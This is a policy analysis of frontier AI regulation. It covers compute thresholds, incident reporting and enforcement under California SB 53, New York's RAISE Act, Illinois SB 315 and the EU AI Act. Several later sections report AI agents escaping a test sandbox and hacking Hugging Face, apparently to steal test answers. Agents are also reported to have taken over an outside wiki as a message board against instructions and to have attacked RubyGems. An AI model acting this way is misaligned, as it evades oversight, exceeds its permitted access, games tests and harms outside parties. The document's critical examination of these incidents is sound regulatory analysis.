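State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 combined the 10^26 threshold with a minimum training cost of $100 million at cloud market prices. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would have become responsible for the result only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. This compute threshold was about four-fifths of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B from scratch, so ordinary customers who adapted a model were unlikely to reach it.

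The cost condition could have raised the main threshold. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million. At that price, the bill would not have covered a run of that size, and the effective threshold would have been about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. At the speed Meta achieved, the same run would have cost $125 million and met the condition. As computing got cheaper, the fixed dollar amount would have exempted ever larger runs.

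The bill would have required a covered developer to write a safety protocol before training, protect the model's weights and be able to shut the model down. It would also have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The bill also placed duties on auditors and companies that rent out computing power, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS describes the shutdown requirement as one of the most controversial provisions, and none of the later state bills it compares includes such a requirement.

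Supporters included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They argued that the leading developers had already promised to test for severe dangers and that the law should require them to do so. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Opponents argued that Congress should regulate frontier models, and that developers would stop publishing weights if they could be liable for what other people did with them. Pho (2026) recalls in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, which was unusual for a state bill.

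In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that its requirements did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, so it would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

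DeepSeek-V3, which came out three months later and was trained with a thirtieth of the bill's compute threshold, supports Newsom's point about size. His point about use is the idea behind the EU's original 2021 proposal and has the same weakness when someone steals a model's weights. Newsom still signed a law with the same 10^26 threshold a year later. The new law required much less of developers, which makes a crude threshold easier to defend.

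### The working group's advice on thresholds

After the veto, Newsom asked for advice from a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17, 2025. According to a California State Senate press release, the report endorsed no particular bill but recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, in which companies disclose their safety practices and others check them.

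The group regarded thresholds as imperfect but necessary, and advised lawmakers to decide what a policy was for before choosing a number. It was sceptical of general tests of company size, such as the number of employees. It considered training compute the most attractive cost-based measure, but thought it worked best alongside other measures for most purposes. It saw promise in risk evaluations and evidence of a model's real-world impact, but also practical problems.

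It also recommended that lawmakers keep thresholds up to date and be ready to replace the metric as well as the number. A new number alone wouldn't account for distillation or inference.

### Whom SB 53 covers

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. A bill analysis from the California Legislature lists its sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Anthropic also supported it. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that the company would have preferred a federal law but said that "powerful AI advancements won’t wait for consensus in Washington".

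The enacted text of California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A specialised protein model would probably fall outside this definition regardless of its training compute, as it would in the EU.

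The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer that pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and adds 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning has therefore trained a frontier model. Heim and Koessler had opposed this kind of cumulative count. The EU's recital also includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the state law doesn't mention.

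The rule is less clear when one company modifies another's model. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another uses 2 × 10^25 more to fine-tune it. The modified model has passed 10^26 and appears to be a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and the second company itself used only a fifth of that amount. A court could read the definition either way. SB 1047's separate threshold for fine-tuning would have avoided this problem.

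Because the definition includes computing power a developer "intends to use", the law covers a developer as soon as it begins a large enough training run. The developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates prevents a company from avoiding the revenue threshold by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales.

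Revenue is easier to check than research spending, the measure in the Carnegie proposal, but the two can classify the same company very differently. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product on sale has almost no revenue, so it would have only the lighter duties even if it trained the most capable model in the world. The revenue test also lags behind growth, since a company that first passes $500 million during 2026 doesn't become a large frontier developer until January 2027.

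The legislature acknowledged these limits in the law's opening findings. It wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but noted that their models might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and that more legislation might then be needed.

### What developers must do

| Duty or consequence under SB 53 | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
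| Basic transparency report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments in that report | No | Yes |
| Published safety framework, which the developer must follow | No | Yes |
| Summaries for the state of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
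| Ban on retaliation against safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Anonymous internal channel for those staff | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The basic transparency report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, along with a way to contact the developer. The developer must publish it before or when it releases the model, and can include it in a longer document such as a model card.

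The most important duty of large frontier developers is to write a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about the risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it secures unreleased weights. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

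The law therefore has a capability threshold as well as a compute threshold, much as Heim and Koessler had recommended. It uses training compute and revenue to determine which companies it covers, and each company's own tests then determine which safeguards a model needs. But companies choose their own capability thresholds, and a company that sets them high or describes them vaguely can follow its framework without doing very much.

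A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The July 2025 version of the bill used a figure of more than 100 deaths, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

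Large frontier developers must also assess the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They send summaries of these assessments to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The requirement covers unreleased models, which a law triggered by release would not cover. According to a later analysis from the California Legislature, late amendments removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements, so the summaries are confidential.

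### Which incidents count

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to, changes or steals a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results
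- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and the model causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The deception must take place outside a test designed to provoke it. Such deception is the only incident that a developer has to report before anyone has suffered harm. In September 2025, legislators narrowed some of the other categories to events that cause harm.

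In California, a developer whose model weights are stolen does not have to report the incident to the state until someone is hurt, even if the model is the most capable in the country. A report at that point would be of little use as a warning. Under the Commission's approach in the EU, the theft is itself a serious incident.

California's law protects employees from retaliation for reporting dangers only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* points out that this excludes most people who work for AI companies. An engineer who discovers by chance that a model has been disabling its monitoring may therefore have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

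### Penalties and the yearly review

Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, and only large frontier developers are liable for them. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no penalty under this provision. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. For a company with revenue just above $500 million, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to €15 million.

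California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, with the first report due by January 1, 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A training compute threshold is simple and developers can apply it before training, but it is hard for outsiders to verify, as the wide error ranges in estimates for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4 show.

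The department can only recommend changes to a definition, and the legislature has to pass a new law to make them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a California State Assembly (2025) committee analysis. California therefore has to review its threshold on a fixed timetable but has no quick way to change it. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold by delegated act but has no timetable for reviewing it.

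The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. For incident reports, the Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow an equally strict federal standard instead of the state one. These provisions would make it easier for California to adapt its law to a federal one.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. That version was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own computation cost more than $5 million, which addressed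 one of the main gaps in a simple compute count.

As passed, RAISE would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An early draft also required outside evaluations, but legislators removed that requirement after fierce opposition, according to CSIS.

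Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it to match California's SB 53. They passed the amendments in early 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended act doesn't ban the release of risky models, and it defines large developers by revenue above $500 million instead of spending on compute. A laboratory that spends heavily on compute but earns little would have had to meet all the requirements of the version passed in June 2025, but it wouldn't count as a large frontier developer under the amended act.

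The main remaining difference from SB 53 is the reporting deadline. New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it, while California allows 15 days. The 72-hour deadline was already in New York's bill in mid-2025, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Developers covered by both laws will probably prepare their reports to meet the New York deadline. But the definition of an incident still generally requires actual harm, so the shorter deadline doesn't alert the state to near misses.

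New York's RAISE Act also requires large frontier developers to file ownership and business information with the state and keep it current, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees the law and can issue rules, which California's scheme mostly lacks. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike California's SB 53, RAISE has no whistleblower protections.

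### Illinois SB 315 and outside audits

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in the first half of 2026, and it had become law by October. It adopts the 72-hour deadline, the ownership filings and the $3 million maximum for later violations, and protects whistleblowers in much the same way as SB 53. Its main addition is a requirement that large frontier developers undergo independent audits. California and New York only require developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, and developers may use none.

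| Provision | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Outside audits | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Ownership filings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |

An audit could fix a weakness of SB 53, under which a developer writes its own rules and then judges whether it has followed them. The audit's value will depend on the auditor, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that SB 315 doesn't set up a system for licensing and supervising auditors. A developer that hires and pays its own auditor has a reason to choose a lenient one, which encourages auditors to be lenient if they want more work. California legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025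 but dropped it before the final vote, so Illinois will be the first of the three states to test whether such audits are practical.

John Bailey defends the general approach of all three laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He argues for starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing particular safety tests into a statute. It works less well for the definition of an incident, which is also a detailed rule and which an event in SB 53's first year soon strained.

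### The first year of SB 53

Most large developers had already published safety frameworks before 2026, as noted in SB 53's findings. The law's main effect was to make these frameworks binding. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, and OpenAI continued to use its Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by how much harm they could enable.

The first public dispute came within six weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the model was the first OpenAI had rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that this rating required special safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have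 put them in place.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this ability. It admitted that its framework was ambiguous on the point. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation.

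OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. The compute threshold and revenue test had correctly identified the company, and OpenAI didn't argue that the model fell below 10^26 operations or that the company was too small. The dispute was about a capability threshold that OpenAI had written for itself. An auditor of the kind Illinois requires might at least have noticed the ambiguity before the release.

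In September, the Midas Project made a second accusation, claiming that OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments for its Astra models, including one on the danger of losing control of them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of about 700 AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents broke out of a supposedly isolated cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the test. An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

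The attack wasn't reportable because it didn't meet the definition's harm requirement, and a lower compute threshold would not have changed that. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception category comes closest, because the agents escaped OpenAI's controls during a test of their hacking skills that wasn't necessarily designed to make them deceive the company. To qualify, they would have had to use deception against OpenAI in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

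SB 1047 would probably have handled the case better. It would have required developers to report within 72 hours any incident that increased the risk of critical harm, including a serious failure of a model's controls, even if no harm had occurred. Wiener now says choosing the narrower law was a mistake. A month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the state to amend the law "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

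Nobody outside the government can yet tell how many incidents developers have reported. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 1, 2027. If three of the four incident categories require actual harm, the number may be very small. That could mean either that the models are safe or that the definition misses most of what goes wrong.

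*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Marta Ziosi and a dozen co-authors on implementing SB 53, treats the law as a way to collect evidence for later policy. It says California will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and it lists the choice of which companies to cover among the most important early decisions. One co-author now works for the Office of Emergency Services.

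### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta had prepared to enforce the state's new AI laws. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) describes his plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". But when he sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, he used older laws. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

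Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs that they had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. In the complaint, he also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and breaking its internal policies. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Many such incidents may therefore fall below SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting.

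OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

SB 53 may still become relevant to the case, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices and plaintiffs can use a breach of another law to show that a practice was unlawful. The claim that OpenAI broke its own policies resembles a claim that it breached SB 53's duty to follow a published framework. But a company can have internal policies outside its framework, so proving one breach wouldn't automatically prove the other.

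The older laws also offer remedies that SB 53 doesn't. Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek a penalty from a developer but has no specific power to ask a court to change how the developer tests models. Bonta's suit asks for such orders and for any profits from the alleged violations. Fines under the older laws are much smaller, at up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the fines would total at most $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements to individual customers.

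A few days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes other incidents involving AI agents, including access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups could not seek penalties under SB 53 because only the Attorney General can. Neither suit depends on a compute threshold, since the Unfair Competition Law applies to companies of any size.

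### The December 2025 order against state laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, to discourage states from regulating AI. It created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. A month earlier, California Attorney General Bonta had joined a coalition of 36 state attorneys general who urged Congress not to displace state AI laws, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025).

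An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. Congress hasn't passed a general statute on frontier AI safety that SB 53 could conflict with. The threat to funding may put more pressure on states, but Hochul still signed RAISE that month, and Illinois enacted SB 315 the following year.

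Elon Musk's xAI, an AI developer, has sued to block two state AI laws. As Simpson notes in *xAI v. Bonta*, in late 2025 it challenged California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and in April 2026 it challenged Colorado's AI Act. Neither is a frontier safety law, and xAI didn't need the executive order to sue.

The California case could still affect SB 53 and its counterparts. xAI argues that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and forces it to speak in violation of the First. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bahrad Sokhansanj writes that companies could make the same arguments against other transparency rules. The trade secrets argument would be harder to make against SB 53, which lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. The free speech argument is a more serious threat,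 because SB 53 requires a company to publish its views on how dangerous its models might be.

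## 2025 to 2026: the EU rules in use and the pressure to change the threshold

The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, five months before California's SB 53 did, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. In July 2025 it published guidelines on which models the duties cover, and most of the large developers then signed a voluntary code on how to meet them. Since August 2026 the Commission has sent formal questions to more than 30 companies. It has also come under pressure to raise the threshold of 10^25 operations, which at least 33 models had passed by mid-2025.

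### Which models count as general-purpose

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so developers have good reason to follow them.

Under the guidelines, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose language because no other type of output lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason to the same extent.

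The number comes from the Act's recital about models with at least a billion parameters. The Commission estimated that eight widely used models of roughly that size took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 floating-point operations to train. The model with the most parameters, 3.8 billion, took the least compute. A model with only 600 million parameters took nearly twice as much because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

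The draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10^22, as the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions shows (*EU Commission*, 2025). The Commission raised it tenfold because several of the smaller models in its first sample came from universities and research nonprofits, which it didn't think the law should cover.

A model can meet both conditions and still fall outside the definition. The Commission gives the example of a speech transcription model trained with 10^24 operations, which generates text but does only one job. A chess or weather model fails the output condition however much compute its developer used. A model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations can still count as general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. That exception will probably matter more each year, since the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling.

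### What goes into the total

For the 10^23 test, developers count only the operations that directly update the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold they must count nearly everything that contributed to the model's abilities:

| Counts towards 10^25 | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other updates to the parameters | Safety evaluations and red-teaming |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
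| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training a larger model that the developer distils into this one |
| | Training separate helper models, such as those that score answers |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

The rule about discarded samples can decide which side of the threshold a model falls on. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations and also generates a trillion tokens of synthetic text for it, using a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The generation takes about 8 × 10^23 operations, for a total of 5.8 × 10^24. If the developer instead generates ten trillion tokens and keeps the best tenth, the generation takes about 8 × 10^24 operations. The total is then 1.3 × 10^25, and the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities.

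Leaving the larger model's training compute out of a distilled model's total has the opposite effect. A developer could use 10^26 operations to train a large model and then distil it into a small one, and the small model's total would include only the compute used to train it and to generate text for it. New York's original RAISE bill had a separate rule for distilled models, but the EU has none, so the Commission would have to designate such a model individually.

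Developers can use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30 percent. The two ways of counting Llama 3.1 405B's compute differ by about 17 percent, so either is acceptable. The margin matters more close to the threshold, where a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith may have used anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its numerical precision, so a developer can't reduce the total by switching to less precise arithmetic.

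### When a developer must give notice, and how it can object

The Act requires a developer to give notice within two weeks of learning that its model will pass 10^25 FLOP, but doesn't define how certain the developer must be. The European Commission expects notice once the developer can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to pass. Developers should therefore estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run begins. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method.

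A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep counting the model's training compute, even after release. The Commission treats everything the developer does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model. If a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and later adds two rounds of reinforcement learning at 1.5 × 10^24 each, the model passes the threshold in the second round, perhaps a year after customers began using it. Companies therefore cannot reset the count by renaming each update.

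A developer that wants to rebut the presumption can send benchmark results with its notice, or forecasts if training hasn't finished. The Commission also considers how far the model is above 10^25, so a developer has an easier case for a model at 1.2 × 10^25 than for one at 10^26. After the Commission accepts an objection, the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

The Act compares a model with the most advanced models of its time, so a new model no better than Inflection-2, the weak 2023 model at the threshold, should now have a strong case for staying out of the tier. But developers make that case when they notify the Commission, and the guidelines describe a later reassessment only for models the Commission has designated. The guidelines don't explain how a model that entered the tier through the compute presumption could leave it once newer models have overtaken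 it.

A company that fails to notify the Commission can be worse off than one that notifies it and has its argument rejected. The Commission can still designate the unreported model and fine the company, and the safety duties apply retroactively from when the model met the condition.

### Changing someone else's model

Many companies fine-tune models that others have built, and the Act doesn't specify when such a company becomes responsible for the result. Under the Commission's rule, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

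Suppose a software company fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B on 200 billion tokens of medical text, updating all the parameters:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (200 × 10^9) ≈ 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP

Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the original model, and a third of that is about 1.3 × 10^25. The company has used only 1.3 percent of the original compute, so it has no duties as a model provider. It would take on those duties only if it trained on more than about 5.2 trillion tokens, which would cost about $16 million in chip rental, assuming the same rate and speed as in the earlier calculation for Meta's training run.

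If it did, the modified model would also belong to the upper tier, because the original does. The company would have to notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties for the new model. Its documentation, copyright policy and training summary would have to cover only the modification.

If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it must instead use a third of the legal threshold, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, this would lower the limit from about 5.2 trillion training tokens to about 1.4 trillion. An original developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore leave its customers with a lower limit.

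The Commission sets the threshold as a proportion of the original model's training compute because fine-tuning a large model takes more compute than fine-tuning a small one on the same data. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach one third and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

The rule has a gap like the one in California's SB 53. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total passes 10^25. The second company doesn't become the provider, because it has added only 22 percent to the original compute, and the first doesn't have to count work that others do independently. Apparently, neither company has to notify the Commission.

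Compute is also a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less than a third of its training compute. The Commission could still treat a small but dangerous modification as a new model, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One of six studies by outside experts published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) proposes looking for changes in the model's behaviour instead of measuring compute.

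### The Code of Practice

The Act requires developers in the upper tier to assess and reduce systemic risks, but leaves the details to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

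A company that signs this chapter must write a safety framework covering at least four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company sets tiers based on what a model can do. The first tier for cyberattacks might describe a model that helps a beginner use known hacking tools, while a higher tier might describe one that can break into well-defended systems by itself. The company must explain what safeguards each tier requires and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before releasing a model.

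As under SB 53, each company writes its own tiers, but the Code requires them to be measurable. At least one must be above the model's current level, so that the company has planned for the next step. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project in California centered on an ability that OpenAI admitted it had no definitive test for. A regulator applying the Code could object to a tier based on such an ability before any model reached it.

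The company must also send the AI Office a model report by the time it releases the model. The report describes the model, the tests and their results, the safeguards, and why the company considers the risk acceptable. In some circumstances the company can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 working days later. It must update the report when it has reason to think the report's conclusions no longer hold.

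The Code generally requires outside testers, although Article 55 of the Act doesn't. A company is exempt from this requirement if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched and found nobody qualified. The Commission accepted in its guidelines that the market for outside evaluators was still developing and that their methods might be inconsistent at first.

The Code also turns the Act's duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" into deadlines. They run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

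| Serious incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A company whose model weights are stolen has five days to tell the EU's AI Office, but California doesn't require it to report the theft until someone is hurt.

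The European Commission says the chapter also covers AI agents, because companies must consider how autonomously a model can act and which tools it can use.

### Who signed, and what signing changes

By August 2025, the companies that had signed the whole Code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

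Meta refused to sign the Code but has the same duties under the Act as OpenAI, which signed it. Meta has to show by other means that it meets them. The European Commission suggests that such companies compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the differences. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. xAI gets the benefits of signing for safety but not for transparency or copyright.

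The Commission focuses on whether signatories to the Code keep their commitments, and it may reduce a fine if they do. But following the Code doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. Only formal European standards can do that, and the Code is a substitute until they exist.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act when it came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before enforcement began. Most of it concerns high-risk AI systems. It postponed the rules for stand-alone systems to December 2027 and for those inside regulated products to August 2028. It did not change Articles 51 to 55, so the 10^25 threshold, the notification procedure and the duties for general-purpose models stayed the same.

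The Commission's 2021 plan started with high-risk uses, but the duties for models became enforceable first. Companies have at least another year before most of the rules for high-risk uses apply.

The new law changed who supervises products built on these models. If the same company or corporate group develops both the model and the system built on it, the AI Office now supervises both, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and regulated products. For example, the AI Office supervises a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model, while national authorities generally still supervise a bank's chatbot built on that model. The law also entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources" but doesn't give a figure.

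A smaller amendment removes the Commission's power to approve a code of practice and give it general validity throughout the EU. The Commission could have used that power to extend the Code to companies that had refused to sign. It now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents national governments.

### Enforcement since August 2026

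The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. Before issuing an order, the Commission will usually hold a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In extreme cases, it can restrict or recall a model in the EU.

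These powers took effect just after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from "a corporate blog post". He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, writes Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission publicly confirmed on September 1 that more than 30 companies had received requests, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some questions were about safety and security, and others about copyright and transparency. Most requests went to companies that weren't already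 talking informally to the AI Office.

Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Office must therefore have a working list of these developers, presumably based at least partly on their notifications. It also opened a complaints tool, a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on general-purpose models. These could help it find capable models below 10^25, which their developers have no practical duty to report.

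A series of incidents involving OpenAI followed. On September 5 the company confirmed that its agents had used an outside wiki as a message board. Thousands of agents had ignored instructions and taken control of the site in May, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). On September 7 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier wouldn't say when it had arrived. OpenAI's managers had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the public did, so the filing date would show whether the company had reported it without undue delay.

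On September 11, researchers revealed that in May OpenAI agents had also attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in Ruby. The Commission knew of the attack and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

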